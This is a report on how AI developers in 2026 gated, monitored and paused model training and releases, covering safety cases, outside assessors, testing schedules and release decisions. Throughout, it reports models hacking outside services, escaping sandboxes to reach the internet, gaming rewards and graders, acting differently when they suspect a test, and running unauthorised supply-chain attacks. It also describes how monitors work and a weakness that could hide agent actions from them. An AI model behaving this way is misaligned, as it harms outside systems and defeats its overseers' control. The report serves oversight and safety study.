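A thief who copies a checkpoint gets it without the classifiers, account checks and monitoring that protect the finished product. The copy could even be a helpful-only model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in April 2026 that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held model weights or customer data. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work.

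Employees may already have access to versions of a model with weaker safeguards than customers get, and may connect them to code and infrastructure that customers can't reach. They can also do this by mistake, and Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from unintentionally running agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) without the usual protections.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. Unauthorised actions by models led to most of the training pauses in 2026, whereas the measures against theft and staff misuse are mainly precautions. But a competent thief may leave no trace, so the lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened.

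METR found that developers' policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. A developer could turn such a test into a gate by requiring it before starting a training run, before staff first use the model, or before running a test that switches the safeguards off.

### What early gates cost

The main objection is that testing every checkpoint would slow research, including safety research. If a developer pauses a 60-day training run for a one-day review after each day of training, the run takes 120 days. Reviewing the model after every 15 days of training reduces the total to 64 days, but a dangerous behavior that appears just after one review could go unnoticed until the next. The developer can avoid the delay by testing a saved copy while training continues, but must then be willing to discard the later training if the copy fails.

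The gates affect safety researchers because they need the newest models and often use the same computers as everyone else. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

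OpenAI reduced the disruption to safety research by moving safety and alignment work to the secured environments first. This isn't always possible. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused computer security evaluations of unreleased models because the evaluations were the dangerous activity. For a while, it collected less evidence about the abilities that worried it most. The objection is therefore right that gates can hinder safety research, but this is a reason to use them sparingly and let safety work through first, and it doesn't make a gate at release sufficient.

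### Anthropic's one-day review

In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before its staff used the model. A day is long enough for a team to run many automated tests in parallel and read some of the transcripts, but not to run expert trials that take weeks or find out how the model behaves on long assignments. OpenAI had the latter problem with another model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use revealed failures OpenAI's earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

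A review of one checkpoint also reveals little about how a fault arose, which is easier to learn by watching training. In the same month, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model had picked this up from training tasks whose instructions mentioned one. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

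Anthropic discarded three days of RL training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, it did not detect the tendency to cheat for rewards until late in training. Closer monitoring made the problem in the later model much easier to correct.

### The training pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped larger parts of their work later in the year. They never stopped everything, and they restarted most of it within weeks.

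| Company and period | What stopped | Evidence behind the decision | What continued | What permitted a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April, about a month | Changes to RL environments | Flaws appearing faster than staff could deal with them | Testing and repair of environments | New specifications and a fresh review of each repaired environment |
| OpenAI, summer, two weeks | RL on the latest models intended for release | The break-in at Hugging Face | Research workloads cleared one by one | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
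| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements in force |
| Anthropic, summer, several weeks | Higher-risk RL environments | Unauthorised access during outside tests | Other RL training | A new classifier, with manual review for some environments |
| OpenAI, September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Attempts to break the company's own defences | Repairs and further security testing |

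#### Anthropic's spring freeze

An RL environment consists of a task, the tools the model may use, and the grader that scores its work. If the grader has a flaw, the model can earn a reward by exploiting it, and training then reinforces cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also discovered the accidental grading of written reasoning described in the previous section. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process.

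During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. The problems included rewards that a model could cheat, broken tasks and faulty settings, so the share that taught models to cheat was probably smaller. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run.

Some flawed environments got past the gate's automated checks. Anthropic also found later that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

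To find out how much these flaws matter, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked internal and outside systems, and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misconduct. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a few bad environments in a large mix, because all 80 rewarded cheating.

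#### OpenAI's summer pause

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and four other services, which the company did not name, in July. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided on each workload separately. It also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

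The finding of 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level in computer security was separate from the break-in, in which Astra had played no part. It triggered OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development. OpenAI paused every internal use of Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights. It announced these steps the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical ability, without waiting for firmer evidence.

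OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. On 18 August it said it was using smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this was after the new requirements were in place, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI did not say what the runs it used to study the model had shown about alignment. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI improved the environment before restarting, but not whether evidence about the model could have kept the run on hold.

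#### Anthropic's paused environments

Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that outside partners ran, not in RL training. The company still paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. This was reasonable because a model in training can have similar tools and similar incentives to work around obstacles.

For its security evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its surroundings, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company adapted the classifier for RL so that training would not reward a model for evading it. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an improved classifier.

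Anthropic also searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In evaluations that used its own isolation tools, it found no case of a model breaking through them to reach outside resources. It did find faulty settings that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of other systems. These findings cover only the evaluations searched and what the automated monitors could recognise.

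The company now also wants a gate before each security evaluation. It asks outside partners to verify, before they begin, that the test environment is sealed and that the task has a legitimate solution. The second check matters because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area.

Johnson describes Anthropic's six-week delay in November as a postponed release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, instead describes it as a delay in pre-training new models, and adds that Anthropic said it had made the decision independently of any security incidents. If InfoCom's account is right, Anthropic delayed the earliest and most expensive stage of training.

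#### The September pause

On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training got past a restriction and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work by its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, although the grader had correctly penalised its behaviour.

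Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, partly through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these problems, restricted network access further and resumed training on 1 October. It says it found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used without its monitors detecting them. This finding does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would have detected.

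OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, which fits a start date of 20 September. The wider pause began later and was somewhat shorter. It was still long enough to uncover serious weaknesses in systems that OpenAI had strengthened only weeks before, so the company's defences at the August restart were weaker than it had believed.

OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

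### Monitoring as a continuous evaluation

A scheduled test examines a single checkpoint, while monitoring examines what the model does throughout training, on tasks that nobody designed as tests. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on staff use and its most advanced RL runs, and did not cover all training and other work involving tools. By August, the company required monitoring for all tool-using RL training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended the requirement to all other tool-using work by Astra.

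OpenAI's system works in stages. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. If something looks suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The most serious cases go to staff.

Stages are necessary because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose a developer monitors a million tasks a day and ten involve serious misconduct. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand produces about 1,000 false alarms. If a slower investigator dismisses 99% of those false alarms, about ten remain. If each stage also catches 95% of the real cases, about nine of the ten reach a person. Staff then have about 19 alerts to read, roughly half of them real, and the slower investigator has examined only about one task in a thousand.

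OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation that the monitored models use to produce their output, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. The increase for a whole training run is smaller, because the run also uses computation to adjust the weights. If producing output took 70% of a run's computation, monitoring would add about 14% to the total. That is a substantial increase, but the run does not have to pause for monitoring.

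#### How quickly an alert stops a run

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something concerning. If a critical security boundary appears to have been crossed, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work, which makes monitoring close to a gate.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors in place, and the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models had escaped. In the real incident, the models breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. The article also reports that when a model reached the internet in September, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing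 the alert three minutes later.

The September result is better evidence than the replay of the July incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it built the new monitors. The September incident was new, and the monitors still caught it within minutes, but nobody was clearly responsible for acting on the detection. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, that staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped, and that they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

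In November OpenAI announced a system called Control Room to close this gap. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output for that job. Once someone cancels the number, the job stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. The mechanism doesn't depend on the researchers' code, which changes often and could contain errors.

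With the September alert times, stopping a run after a full 30-minute review would now take about 49 minutes (15 + 3 + 30, plus 35 seconds). Nearly all of that time goes to detecting and deciding, so a faster switch would hardly help. Control Room also cannot undo what the model did in the meantime. Monitoring therefore limits how long an unsafe run continues, while a gate before the run can prevent it from starting.

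### Safety cases for training runs

On 29 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases for RL training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a three-part argument: training makes the model unlikely to misbehave, containment keeps it from causing harm if it does, and monitoring detects what containment fails to stop.

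For the first part, OpenAI recommends removing flawed tasks, penalising models that exploit a grader, and hiding models' reasoning from automated graders. It also recommends tracking how often a model recognises a test, and setting thresholds in advance that would block further work. For containment, it recommends that developers repeatedly attack their own research systems, using checkpoints from their most advanced runs. For monitoring, it wants live alerts that can pause a run automatically, and records that neither a model nor a careless employee can alter.

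OpenAI had already been using some form of safety case. In its report on the September incident, it wrote, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second held. Writing them down made it easier to see what had failed and what had to be repaired before a restart. But the assumptions, as OpenAI summarises them, did not include that someone would stop the run promptly after an alert, which turned out to matter.

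#### When several defences fail together

A safety case that relies on several defences is strong only if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that containment fails in 2% of runs and monitoring misses 5% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in 0.1% of runs (0.02 × 0.05). But a model skilled enough to escape may also be skilled at hiding. If monitoring misses half of actual escapes, the figure rises to 1%, even though containment fails no more often.

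An agent could have used the weakness that METR and Redwood found to act without being monitored, so it is hard to assume that containment and monitoring fail independently. OpenAI's attacks on its own systems are a sensible way to look for connections between these defences. They would be more informative if the attacking agents had to escape and avoid detection in the same exercise, because separate tests would not show how often both defences fail together.

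#### A model that changes during the run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, but according to the paper, the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI systems is still in its early stages. The definition fits a release candidate fairly well, because the developer can specify the model and who will use it.

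A safety case fits a training run less well. The developer can fix the context, including the network connections and tools, but the run is meant to change the system, so an argument that holds for the first checkpoint may not hold for the last. The case therefore has to cover every checkpoint the run could plausibly produce, including some more capable than any model the developer has tested.

A developer could apply the idea of a safety buffer to containment by showing that the environment can withstand something stronger than today's best checkpoint, such as a team of agents with more time, more attempts and better information than the model in training will have. The case for containment would still depend on a forecast of how much the model will improve. If the model improved more than expected during the run, the developer would need a new case.

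OpenAI partly accepts this difficulty. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before. The proposal also covers only RL training, not staff use or release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough, but thought implementing it fully would be far better than current practice.

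By November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have an approved safety case, which Control Room links to the job. This made a recommended step mandatory before work begins. How much protection it gives depends on who approves the cases and how often they reject them. A large developer runs many jobs, and approval could become routine if most of them reuse the same standard argument.

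### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI assesses the model and the safeguards to judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it will have.

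OpenAI's protections change between research and internal use. During research, OpenAI is less certain that the model is aligned, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Isolation becomes impractical once staff use the model for real work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can then give it access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, along with controls on the surrounding system and live monitoring to stop it from getting around restrictions or leaking data.

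The first review therefore has to assess how the model will behave with wider access, which is harder than establishing whether it behaved well during research. Good behaviour in a sealed environment is only partial evidence, because the model may have had no opportunity there to leak a company's secrets or damage its systems. Restricted staff use, such as the period OpenAI required for Astra, can supply some of the missing evidence before access widens.

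The reviews have most of the features of a gate. They control a specific step, and OpenAI says it has been willing to hold models back, naming GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. The authority behind the reviews is less clear. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which allows a model to advance without the group's review.

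#### Outside assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and staff use, and are meant to complement the safety cases. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

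Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record from internal use is much weaker evidence if the model can subvert its developer without leaving signs in its reasoning. The first claim is useful because it concerns the cause of the behaviour, which someone can investigate by reading the training records even if the model hides what it has learned.

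Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The terms he quotes cover what assessors may see and publish, but not whether they can delay a training run.

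### Thresholds for building stronger models

On 30 November OpenAI proposed an industry-wide gate. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed levels of capability. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind.

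OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th correct token a probability of *pᵢ*, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is suitable for a gate on training because developers can track it throughout pre-training, long before the model can do the tasks in an ordinary capability test.

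Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a common standard. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Two models could have the same perplexity and very different abilities after RL. OpenAI has published figures for its models, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

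At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI chose this criterion because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. This also makes the gate difficult to operate, because a developer can measure how well it monitors its current model but would be asking for permission to build a stronger one, on which its monitors will probably work less well.

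## From test results to a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have hundreds of test results from different checkpoints and testers, and some of them will conflict. No formula turns these results into a yes or a no, so the decision depends on who assembles the evidence, who has final authority, what options they have and how long the testers had to work.

### Who compiles, advises and decides

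At OpenAI, staff compile the evidence, the Safety Advisory Group advises, the leadership decides and the board can reverse the decision. The staff have more influence than their rank suggests, because the advisory group mostly sees the evidence they selected. The board's power weakens after launch, when a reversal may come too late to prevent harm.

Anthropic relies more on one official. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the procedure as of April 2026. Specialists write up their findings on the model's abilities, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the model changes the conclusions of the latest Risk Report. A single officer can act quickly and is easy to hold responsible, but Anthropic describes no equivalent of OpenAI's advisory group, which can give the leadership a contrary recommendation.

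Anthropic also allows itself to spend less effort on determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards required at that threshold are already in place. Testers can then focus on questions that could still change the decision, but the decision depends more heavily on the safeguards working.

#### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), responsibility for areas such as biology and computer security went to senior staff in existing teams.

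OpenAI disputes this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. The spokesperson added that the research leaders for computer security, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published this reply.

In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks. For a release decision, it matters whether anyone still looks at all the evidence together. A model just below the threshold in three areas might worry someone who saw all three results, even if each specialist saw only a pass. On OpenAI's account, Jain would be the one who sees all the results.

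TNW also gives an argument for the new arrangement, that it puts the people who assess a danger next to the engineers who can fix it. The drawback is that the assessors may then work in the teams trying to ship the product. About a week after the reported change, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level, so the arrangement didn't prevent an inconvenient finding. But the evidence on Astra was strong, and a case with less clear evidence would be a better test.

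### Choices between yes and no

Someone who can only approve or refuse a release will be reluctant to refuse, because that could waste months of work. Intermediate options make it easier to be cautious. OpenAI used several for GPT-6 Astra.

More testing is worthwhile as long as the result could change what the company does. On 7 August, OpenAI knew only that it could not rule out Critical ability in computer security. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.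 OpenAI used these results to settle the classification on 1 September.

Stronger safeguards make more sense once testers have established the danger. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The company added classifiers and live monitoring to catch harmful requests that Astra didn't refuse, and expected them to interrupt some legitimate work too.

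A developer can also release a model but limit who can use its riskier abilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a small group, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, would get Astra's full security abilities first. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to widen access once it was confident that the model helped defenders without helping attackers too much. OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to become confident quickly.

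Delaying a release gives the developer time for the other measures, but it reduces risk after release only if the developer uses that time well. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed Astra's delay of several weeks partly to the pause after the Hugging Face incident and partly to extra safety work. Cancellation is the most expensive choice, but it does not depend on any safeguard working after customers have access to the model. According to Forlini, OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face.

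### Three ways to schedule the tests

Suppose a full set of safety tests takes 21 days. Starting the tests when training ends delays the release by 21 days. If the developer instead tests a snapshot taken 21 days before training ends, the results arrive on the last day of training and don't delay the release, but they apply to an older model. As a compromise, the developer can run the full set on the snapshot and then spend 4 days repeating the fastest tests on the release candidate.

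To compare the risks, suppose the last 21 days of training have a 10% chance of introducing a serious fault. The full tests would find 90% of such faults, and the 4-day repeat would find 60%. If the full tests reveal a fault, the developer needs 10 days to repair it and 4 days to check the repair.

| Schedule | Delay if the model passes | Delay if the full tests find a fault | Chance of releasing a fault from the last 21 days |
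|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests after training | 21 days | 35 days | 1% |
| Full tests on the snapshot only | None | 14 days | 10% |
| Snapshot, then a 4-day repeat | 4 days | 14 days | 4% |

With these invented numbers, the 4-day repeat lowers the risk by 6 percentage points. Running the full tests instead lowers it by only 3 more points and takes another 17 days. The compromise therefore looks attractive, especially since it reveals older faults three weeks sooner.

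However, a quick repeat of the automated tests may miss the faults that matter most, such as a new ability that the model gains late in training and that only an expert would recognise. Whether a snapshot's other results still hold depends on the safety buffer.

Testing at the end avoids this problem, but by then the company may have announced a release date, promised the model to customers and reserved the computers to run it. Every day of testing visibly costs money, and the easiest way to recover a day is to cut a test. If the company tests only the snapshot, nobody checks what changed afterwards.

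For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used something close to the compromise. It ran automated weapons-related tests on several snapshots, but it ran the slower expert red teaming and uplift trials only on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It compared the automated scores and concluded that the earlier snapshot was about as capable in the relevant ways as the final model. The comparison is reasonable evidence that there was no large change, but this approach relies on the automated tests to show that the slower ones did not need to be repeated.

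### How much time testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its latest models from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts can be true, because automation saves much more time on test questions than on trials with experts.

OpenAI doesn't publish a full record of how long its own staff spend testing each model, but some outside testers' access periods are public. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists many of them up to April 2026, compiled with the help of an AI model and some manual checks. The table adds two later cases. One of the testers is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation.

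| Model | Release | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
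| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | About 17 days from first access to final report |

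These figures don't show a steady decline. The longest periods are in 2025, after the Financial Times report, and SecureBio's most recent one is also fairly long. For GPT-4, by contrast, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the release in March 2023. That contrast fits the claim that months had become days or weeks, but the table doesn't show what happened to testing by OpenAI's own staff. Developers may also disclose only some periods, so these cases may not be typical.

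The periods are short by the standard regulators have since set. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. Only METR's access to GPT-5 clearly comes close to this. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, though its active work took three weeks.

Testers who have little time with a model may not reach a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, expected the experiments it needed to take much longer, and gave no formal assessment. It had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and had fast access to a checkpoint with readable reasoning for only two of them. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Both models went on sale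 anyway, so Apollo's testing provided information for those launches but was not a condition of them.

### Three decisions of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic restricted one model, and OpenAI released one and withheld another. In all three cases, the developers worried about computer security or unauthorised actions.

| Model | Main evidence | Outcome | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Selected partners only, for defensive work | Weaknesses in testing that Anthropic found late |
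| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical ability in computer security, but better behaviour than Sol in OpenAI's tests | Broad release, with the strongest security functions limited | Unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations, and reasoning that is harder to monitor |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI withheld the planned October release | How often it strayed, and how much would have been acceptable |

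#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would be low even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic restricted the model largely because the model's skill in computer security could help attackers as much as defenders.

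Anthropic noticed this skill while staff were using and testing an early version of the model, which they had from 24 February. On 7 April, it announced that only partners who maintain important software would get the model. Anthropic therefore made its most cautious release decision by judgement, in an area where its formal thresholds did not require caution. This is a good argument for letting decision-makers be more cautious than the rules require. It is also a reason to doubt the rules, since a less careful company could have followed the same policy and released the model widely.

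Anthropic disclosed that, late in the process, it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate Mythos Preview's abilities and to rely too heavily on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Because the model scored near the top of many of the company's most objective tests, Anthropic had to rely more on trends and on reports from staff, which it called "inherently subjective". It was less confident that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research than it had been for any earlier model. Restricting access limits the harm if these judgements are wrong, but it doesn't protect the company's own systems from the model.

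#### GPT-6 Astra

Before it could release Astra, OpenAI had to make the case that outsiders would find it hard to misuse the model's Critical abilities and that the model would not take harmful actions of its own. The limits on access and the stronger refusals addressed misuse. To support the second claim, OpenAI relied mainly on tests in which Astra respected restrictions better than Sol did.

One of these was a honeypot test, which offers the model a tempting but forbidden target. It used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation during which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. In a similar test before the release, AISI gave Astra difficult security problems and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026)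 reports AISI's results, published on 28 September, which suggest the opposite of OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | A vulnerable internal service next to the permitted target | Open-source software on a simulated internet |
| Environment | Simulated, with safeguards that observed but did not block | Simulated, with the classifiers for computer security switched off |
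| What the rate measures | Attempts to reach the forbidden target | Completed attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Several differences in the test conditions could explain this. OpenAI built its honeypot after the Hugging Face incident, when it was also strengthening Astra's training on security restrictions. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of target without learning to respect security restrictions in general. OpenAI also found that Astra often reasoned in the honeypot test about whether the task was deliberately impossible, so it may sometimes have behaved well because it suspected a test.

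Astra also misbehaved far less often when its instructions were clearer. In the runs that OpenAI reported in the system card, AISI at first did not tell Astra whether it could use the internet, and Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. Customers can therefore lower the risk by stating limits clearly. But many won't, and even a rate of 0.4% would mean about 40 attacks in 10,000 tasks of this kind if no other safeguard stopped them.

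Astra's greater skill probably explains some of the gap between the models. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and Sol may have been willing to attempt more attacks than it could finish. But skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two never did. But when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated.

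An important weakness of AISI's test is that other language models simulated the internet and the software developers, and Astra sometimes noticed the inaccuracies. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before taking unauthorised actions, so Astra might do the same.

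##### What OpenAI knew at release

OpenAI knew of the problem before AISI published on 28 September. Its system card of 3 September already reported the 60 attacks in 499 runs, and the card's change log mentions no later addition on the subject. OpenAI also had a warning from an earlier AISI test with live internet access. In August, it reported that Sol had been involved in two of the 19 cases in which models went out of scope during that test.

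The comparison with Sol and GPT-5.5 seems to have been new to the public on 28 September, since the card gave no rates for those models on this test. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so its later figure of 29.2% probably comes from different runs, and the rise from 12% doesn't mean Astra had got worse. AISI's finding was public on launch day but easy to miss, because OpenAI opened the card with the seven points it considered most important, including that Astra was better aligned than Sol, and left the finding out of them.

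The release was still defensible on the evidence OpenAI had. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, and OpenAI had added monitoring to all of Astra's tool use by customers. In OpenAI's simulation of staff coding tasks, Astra recognised more often than Sol that it was being evaluated (9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8%). When OpenAI excluded those tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so this awareness probably doesn't explain the improvement.

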